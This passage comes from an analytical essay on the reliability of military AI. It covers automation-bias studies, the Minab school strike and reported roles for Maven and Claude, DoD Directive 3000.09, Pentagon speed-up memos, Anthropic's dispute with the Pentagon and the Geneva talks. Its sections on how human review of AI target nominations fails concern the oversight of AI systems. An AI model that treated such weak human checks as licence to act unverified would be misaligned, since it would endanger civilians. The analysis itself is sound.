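The usual reply is that a commander chooses the target, with advice from analysts and lawyers, and the tool is only one of several sources. Intelligence has always included unreliable sources, such as frightened informants and blurred photographs. Informants are not required to have a safety case, and officers know how to weigh one report against another.

The reply is good when the sources are independent. If a network labels a building "barracks" and a patrol that visited it last week agrees, the network's error rate matters much less. But Maven, as Stanley describes it, gathers the radar, images and intercepts before anyone sees them. An officer looking at the combined output may believe she has five independent sources, although one program has interpreted them all. And if all five rely on the same old database entry, their agreement is very weak evidence.

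An informant also produces only a few reports a month, whereas a tool can nominate hundreds of targets in a day. The same flaw in the tool affects all of those nominations, and people have to check them as fast as the tool produces them.

### What experiments show about the human check

Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this with students in a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and prompted them to respond. It was very reliable, but on a few occasions it failed to prompt them when it should have. Students without the computer caught about 97% of those events, and students with it caught about 59%. When the computer gave an instruction that the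 gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

If the analysts checking the 99 harmless vehicles in the earlier example did no better than those students, they would fail to catch 64 of them. Analysts who caught nine in ten would miss 10. This comparison is only an illustration, because students in a laboratory have little training and nobody dies if they are wrong.

Professionals make these errors too. In a related study, *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots in a simulator made both kinds. Some later "remembered" seeing evidence that had not been there. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, although pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. These results cast doubt on whether stating in a regulation that the commander is responsible would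 fix the human check.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to targeting, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it, while those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. Training may therefore help, but a short course could do harm if it gives officers just enough knowledge to be confident.

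These experiments show that a programme cannot assume the check works just because a competent person performs it. None of them measures how often a trained targeting team, with lawyers and several layers of review, approves a bad nomination. An air force could estimate that rate by inserting known errors into the list during exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### How long do reviewers have?

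The most specific claim about review times comes from Gaza. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. According to the magazine, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, the army knew that it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 10% rate held throughout, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

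The public record of the war with Iran covers the pace of the attacks but not the time spent on review. Livingstone reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a claim that advanced AI tools can turn work that took hours or days "into seconds".

Armed forces prepare most fixed targets long before a war, so it does not follow that someone approved a target every 86 seconds. If reviewers spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in the two days before the first strike, the work would take 500 hours, which ten or eleven people on duty around the clock could do. Careful review was therefore possible, but it may not have taken place, and the United States has not published its review times.

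### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed much of an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to at least 175, and most of them were children. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March, citing an official who was not authorised to speak publicly, that the US military had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault.

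The best-supported explanation is outdated information about the building, which had once belonged to an Iranian naval facility. Futurism, relaying The New York Times, says Central Command officers created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the people who needed his note never saw it because the systems were not connected.

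Sources disagree about AI's role. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who thought the compound had probably been on a target list that people had built over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for computer vision software to compare old satellite pictures with newer ones, which showed new walls and a separate entrance. It isn't clear whether anyone asked. Albergotti argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, since even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

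Bloomberg reported in October, however, that investigators had found that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery all contributed to the strike on a school in Iran (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was giving his opinion rather than reporting a finding.

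These accounts may be compatible. People could have put the compound on the list years ago, and Maven could have brought up the entry on the day of the strike, paired it with a missile and made it look current. In that case, people made the original error, and officers trusted the tool that repeated it. This is a guess. As of late October 2026, the Pentagon had not released its report, although officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. The public evidence does not establish what role, if any, AI played in the strike.

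Reports about Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, need similar care. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Decoder says that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Futurism, the New York Times' sources said only that Claude worked with Maven to "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers, which are far from being approved targets. None of these accounts shows that Claude suggested the school.

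Even if AI had no role, the Minab strike weakens the argument that the commander makes the decision. The process included analysts, a list that military lawyers could review, and a routine for rechecking targets before the strike, but the school stayed on the list. A reviewer who compares a target with the database it came from will find that they match, even if the database is wrong. Armed forces rely on human checks like these to catch a model's mistakes.

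### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI (hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), the witnesses mainly warned that a human approval step may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped.

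The witnesses were giving their judgement, and the hearing made no finding about Minab. Their warning is consistent with the experiments on automation bias, which are better evidence for it than the testimony. Congress lacks a figure from real operations, such as the share of nominations that reviewers reject. Reviewers who reject one in three are probably exercising judgement, but a rate of one in 1,000 would mean either that the tool is very accurate or that reviewers have stopped checking, and Congress would need to know which.

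### Whose deaths count as mishaps?

Safety engineers would already have an entry in their hazard log for the drone gun described earlier shooting down a friendly helicopter. They may have no entry for an air force destroying a school because a database lists it as a naval building, even though that kills many more people. In that case, the aircraft, missile and fuze all work, and the missile hits the target someone selected.

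The American standard's definition of a mishap doesn't obviously exclude such a case, since nobody has suggested that the officers planned to kill schoolchildren. The exclusion comes more from habit than from the definition. System safety developed around accidents with aircraft, missiles and ammunition, which mostly killed the people who handled them, while commanders and their lawyers were responsible for choosing targets.

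Those lawyers apply the laws of war, which require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They judge one attack at a time, on the information available when the commander decides. This is a sensible way to judge a commander, but it is poorly suited to judging a tool because it doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong. If a tool is wrong about one target in 100, and its wrong nominations look the same as its correct ones, a lawyer could review 1,000 nominations, find each approval reasonable, and let ten wrong ones through. Nobody in that review has the job of asking about the error rate, as a safety engineer does before a tool enters service.

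There have been attempts to join the two. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that it called for deeper planning before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians are and closer analysis of the risks. The 2023 amendments to the American system-safety standard also concerned civilian harm. The Trump administration ended the 2022 programme in 2025, months before the war. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. This is plausible but impossible to check for any one strike.

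According to The Straits Times, the House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give a House committee the Minab report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. For decades, air forces have learned from crashes by investigating each one and telling the people who could prevent the next. They can't learn from targeting errors in the same way if the findings stay secret.

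*TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since Minab and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, though this is a weak source for an important claim. If the report is true, verification may be a better use of machine learning than nominating targets. A model that compares new satellite pictures with old ones and holds any target that has changed can be wrong quite often without killing anyone, because a false alarm only causes a delay and another review. If the model missed a change, the target list would be no worse than before, provided that reviewers didn't start to treat the absence of a hold as approval.

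## Do military rules require the split, and are they changing?

The main American and British rules contain no general ban on learned components in safety-critical functions. The split mostly follows from the standards of proof described earlier. A US programme may use a neural network in such a function if it can satisfy airworthiness officials with tailored evidence, or if a senior enough official accepts the risk of proceeding without that evidence. Developers of learned components rarely have such evidence, so most learned components stay out of these functions.

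One recent Pentagon rule mentions both AI and safety-critical functions, but it concerns AI that writes code. Since 8 September 2026, a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functionality, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The AI's output is still ordinary code that a reviewer can trace to a requirement, so writing code is probably the easiest way for machine learning to contribute to flight control.

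### Autonomy is not the same as learning

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who chooses the target, regardless of whether their software follows hand-written rules or uses machine learning. This edition took effect on 25 January 2023. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first edition in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

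A weapon is autonomous under the directive if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but "all tanks of this model" does not.

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt. These include weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against sudden attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they shoot only at equipment, such as missiles and drones.

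| Weapon | What chooses the target | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's launcher that fires automatically under a written rule | Rule-based software | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Exempt |
| Drone gun that fires on a network's label unless the operator stops it | Learned component | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Exempt |
| Drone gun whose operator picks each target after seeing the label | Operator | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
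| Armed drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Either kind of software | Autonomous | Required twice |

The network in the table's second weapon needs the most demanding analysis under the safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, yet the weapon needs no senior review. The exemption suits the rule-based defences that navies have operated for decades, but the Department did not limit it to them. The programme would still have to apply the safety standard, because the directive requires that of every weapon it covers.

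The boundary between the classes can also move during an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide, so the swarm's software has to identify which tanks belonged to the formation the operator chose.

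### What the directive asks testers to show

Every weapon the directive covers must go through "rigorous" verification and realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Testers need sufficient confidence that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or ask the operator for more input. They must also look for unexpected behaviour caused by parts of the system interacting. Once the weapon is in service, its owner must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests.

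If the weapon contains AI, testers must also verify that the AI is robust "according to design requirements" and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram it on new data. The directive sets no pass mark for any of this. It uses the terms "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels", and makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

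That under secretary must also oversee "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of a weapon. For the AI elements, the under secretary must work with the Pentagon's AI office on testable requirements for the Department's ethical principles, such as being "traceable" and "reliable". The Department did not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that nobody could write a detailed requirement for a task like "recognise a tank".

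Two of the requirements can conflict. Developers must be able to correct a learned component quickly, but if the new algorithm makes the weapon substantially different from the one senior officials approved, the weapon needs a new review before development and another before fielding. An air force that retrained its model within days of encountering a new decoy could satisfy the first requirement but trigger the second. How often this would happen depends on what counts as "substantially" different, which the Department has not defined.

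The Pentagon also has not defined the directive's best-known phrase, that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. It does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 edition, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 edition did not add a requirement to have one.

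### What happens in practice

The senior review may never have stopped a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and in 2023 the outlet still could not tell whether one had (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no programme had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the Department had waived it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the testing requirements still apply. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that would make notification of such waivers a requirement under federal law.

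In another respect, officials describe a practice stricter than the rule. One told Bloomberg, in a report NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Just Security found no reports of the United States deploying an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets. It cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision. The drones' users choose to keep this limit and could drop it without changing the hardware.

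The best evidence that programmes fall short of the rules is an October report by the Government Accountability Office, summarised in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Department's "responsible AI" tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service.

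The review's sample of ten projects was small, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions. But for weapons, the directive itself requires monitoring, so an official's uncertainty about whether it will happen is more serious than neglect of the memo. The office that teaches programmes about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February.

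### Two guides to testing AI

The Department has more detailed guidance on how to test AI. In December 2024 its operational test office, which checks whether weapons work when their intended users operate them, issued procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In February 2025 the Pentagon's research and engineering staff published a guidebook on developmental testing, which engineers do while building a system.

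For the drone gun described earlier, developmental testers would examine the training data, test the network on pictures not used in training, and look for the amount of haze or the viewing angle at which it starts to fail. They would then test it again once it was installed in the gun. Operational testers would give the gun to soldiers at a base, fly drones and helicopters past, and measure how well the soldiers and the network performed together.

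Both documents leave the hardest decision, what error rate to accept, to the programme. The testers can measure how often the gun mistakes a helicopter for a drone, but there is no common limit to compare the result with. A good programme office will set a strict limit and pay for enough trials to check it, but one that is short of time can still produce a test report after setting a loose limit or running too few trials for the result to mean much.

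### Has the directive been revised?

A revision is overdue. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report, says that no new edition had appeared by the end of September. There was still no public sign of one in early December, so the 2023 edition remains the latest public text.

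In the memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that any AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is more demanding, because a system must maintain its performance even outside its intended operating conditions. The road-sign network described earlier would struggle to meet that requirement because it was trained only on German photographs.

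The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days, by 3 October. These could matter more than a new directive, because they might finally define how much evidence is enough. But the agencies may classify them, and the White House promised publication only "where appropriate".

NDTV reports that the Pentagon revised its unreleased targeting doctrine in April. The new version anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but supplies none. Doctrine describes how forces expect to fight and does not replace the directive, but this revision suggests what the directive's next edition may have to allow.

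### "Delay is a risk"

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy to make the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, an "AI-first" force. He argued that moving too slowly was more dangerous than using AI imperfectly aligned with its users' intentions. In May 2025 he had cut the operational test office's staff by about half, to 46 people, and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save about $300 million a year. Critics in Congress replied that so few people could not properly oversee the testing of major weapons.

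ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September memo that extends the argument about delay to counter-drone weapons. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting for such a weapon alongside the risk of using it. Officials must give interim approval when tests point to "low or manageable risk", and anyone who refuses a request must explain why in writing. Legal reviews should take about ten days. According to a department release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo does not authorise any compromise to safety.

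The argument can be right. Suppose a gun would save one life a month at a base under regular drone attack, and three more months of testing have a one-in-ten chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise bring down a helicopter with four people aboard. Waiting would lose three lives, while skipping the tests would lose 0.4 on average. At a base that nobody is attacking, waiting would lose no lives, so it would be better to finish the tests. The memo covers both kinds of base, and its title refers to American airspace, where there are many civilian aircraft that could be hit by mistake.

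The one-in-ten figure is the weak point because nobody knows it before the tests, and people running a rushed programme have a strong incentive to guess low. An official can't tell whether a risk is "manageable" without some measure of its size.

The memo also bars the armed services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. This seems reasonable for a gun that follows written rules, since the rules are the same everywhere. A learned classifier's error rate, however, can change with the weather, the light and the local aircraft. Moving a gun that uses one from the desert where it was approved to a snowy base ought to count as a material change. A reviewer thinking mainly of hardware could easily miss that, because the gun and its software would be identical.

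Project Agincourt, a broader programme, began two days later. It is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (C4ISRNET, 2026) presents the command as an answer to buying procedures that can't keep pace with technology. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders were setting near-term deadlines by December. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The Pentagon would decide which ones to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and performance in combat.

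The Nimrod's safety paperwork did not prevent the deaths of its crew. An exercise with tired soldiers and jammed radios will expose faults that no document would, but it is much less likely to expose rare ones. If a drone flies 300 exercise sorties without attacking the wrong target, its true error rate could still be as high as 1% per sortie, at 95% confidence. With thousands of drones in service, that rate would mean dozens of wrong attacks. Combat would supply more data, but the errors it revealed would include people killed by mistake.

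Who judges the exercises also matters. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that a Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational testing. This would not be very unusual, since the armed services already have their own test units. But the central test office, which Hegseth halved, exists to check such units from outside.

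### Anthropic's refusal

The sharpest public argument about reliability has come from a supplier. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that his company would not knowingly provide them for that purpose. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence, and said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. (Anthropic also objected to mass surveillance of Americans, which is a separate matter.)

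The Department's response was mainly about who decides how the models are used. It wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and its spokesman said it had no interest in AI weapons that operate without human involvement. When Anthropic would not drop its limits, the Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Neither side published test results for a language model controlling a weapon, so the dispute produced no new evidence on reliability.

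Amodei's claim is easier to support than to refute with public evidence. Frontier language models are far larger than any network that today's verifiers can handle, and no published standard describes how to approve one for a safety-critical function. The Department's position also has some merit. If each supplier sets its own limits, a commander may discover during an operation that a tool will not do something the law allows. That is a reason for the government to set the limits itself, but it does not settle what evidence the government should require before setting them.

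C4ISRNET had reported by 1 October that an appeals court upheld the designation, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the White House has made the Department's position general policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the June memorandum as requiring agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

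### Should generative AI be banned from weapon control?

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who is now an engineering professor at George Mason University, wants governments to ban generative AI from controlling weapons. Generative models, which include language models, produce text or images by predicting what is likely to come next. Their developers have found no way to stop them from hallucinating altogether, so Cummings concludes that nobody should let such a model control something that can kill people.

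Her ban would not apply to some learned components, such as a small frozen network that recognises radar signals or an agent like Centaur. It would still be stricter than the directive, under which a language model could in principle control a weapon if it passed the tests and reviews.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a direct reply. One objection to a ban is that it fixes in law a judgement about today's models, while a test requirement would keep out an unreliable model now and admit a reliable one later. This objection is weaker because the Department has no test with a set pass mark. As long as each programme can choose its own threshold, a ban has the advantage that a programme can't loosen it to save time.

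### Britain, Europe and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It is more specific than most allies' documents. Under it, named senior officers are responsible for AI in their part of the Ministry, riskier projects go to more senior people for approval, and teams are expected to keep checking a system for as long as it is in use. JSP 936 adds to the existing safety rules, so a learned component in a flight control system would still have to meet the Military Aviation Authority's requirements. Britain has also said it will not use weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as open to interpretation as the American one.

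NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Under the reliability principle, which closely resembles the American version, AI should have well-defined uses, and its owners should test it within those uses throughout its life. In a 2025 white paper, the European Defence Agency brought together recommendations on trustworthy AI as advice to governments. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, exempts systems that serve only military purposes. A European air force that wanted a neural network in its flight controls would therefore meet resistance mainly from its airworthiness authority.

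### Controllability in China

China's public position comes closest to treating learning itself as the danger. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" weapon: it is lethal, it operates without human intervention throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

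The last feature would rule out a model that keeps learning in use, but not a frozen one. If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, as the wording suggests, the position restricts China very little, because hardly any army would want a weapon it could not stop.

Chinese specialists writing for each other sound more worried. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Some writers doubted that military AI was trustworthy enough and complained of poor data and inadequate testing, much as American engineers do. These are individual views, and the Chinese military has published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09 to check them against. Outsiders know even less about which functions it gives to machine-learning software.

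### The Geneva talks

International law is unlikely to settle the matter soon. According to RTVI's summary of a Washington Post report, American and Russian diplomats spent the last hours of a Geneva session that ended on 4 September removing several requirements from a draft text on autonomous weapons. These included requirements that such weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that a person check AI-selected targets before an attack. The account comes from unnamed sources at a closed meeting, and neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

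Three months earlier, Trump had made reliability a condition for any AI that American forces adopt. The United States may object only to letting other countries judge whether it has met that condition. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that a further conference in Geneva ended in November without binding rules. Nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt such rules quickly, but the talks require unanimity, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The delegates gave themselves two more years to produce proposals, which may be voluntary.
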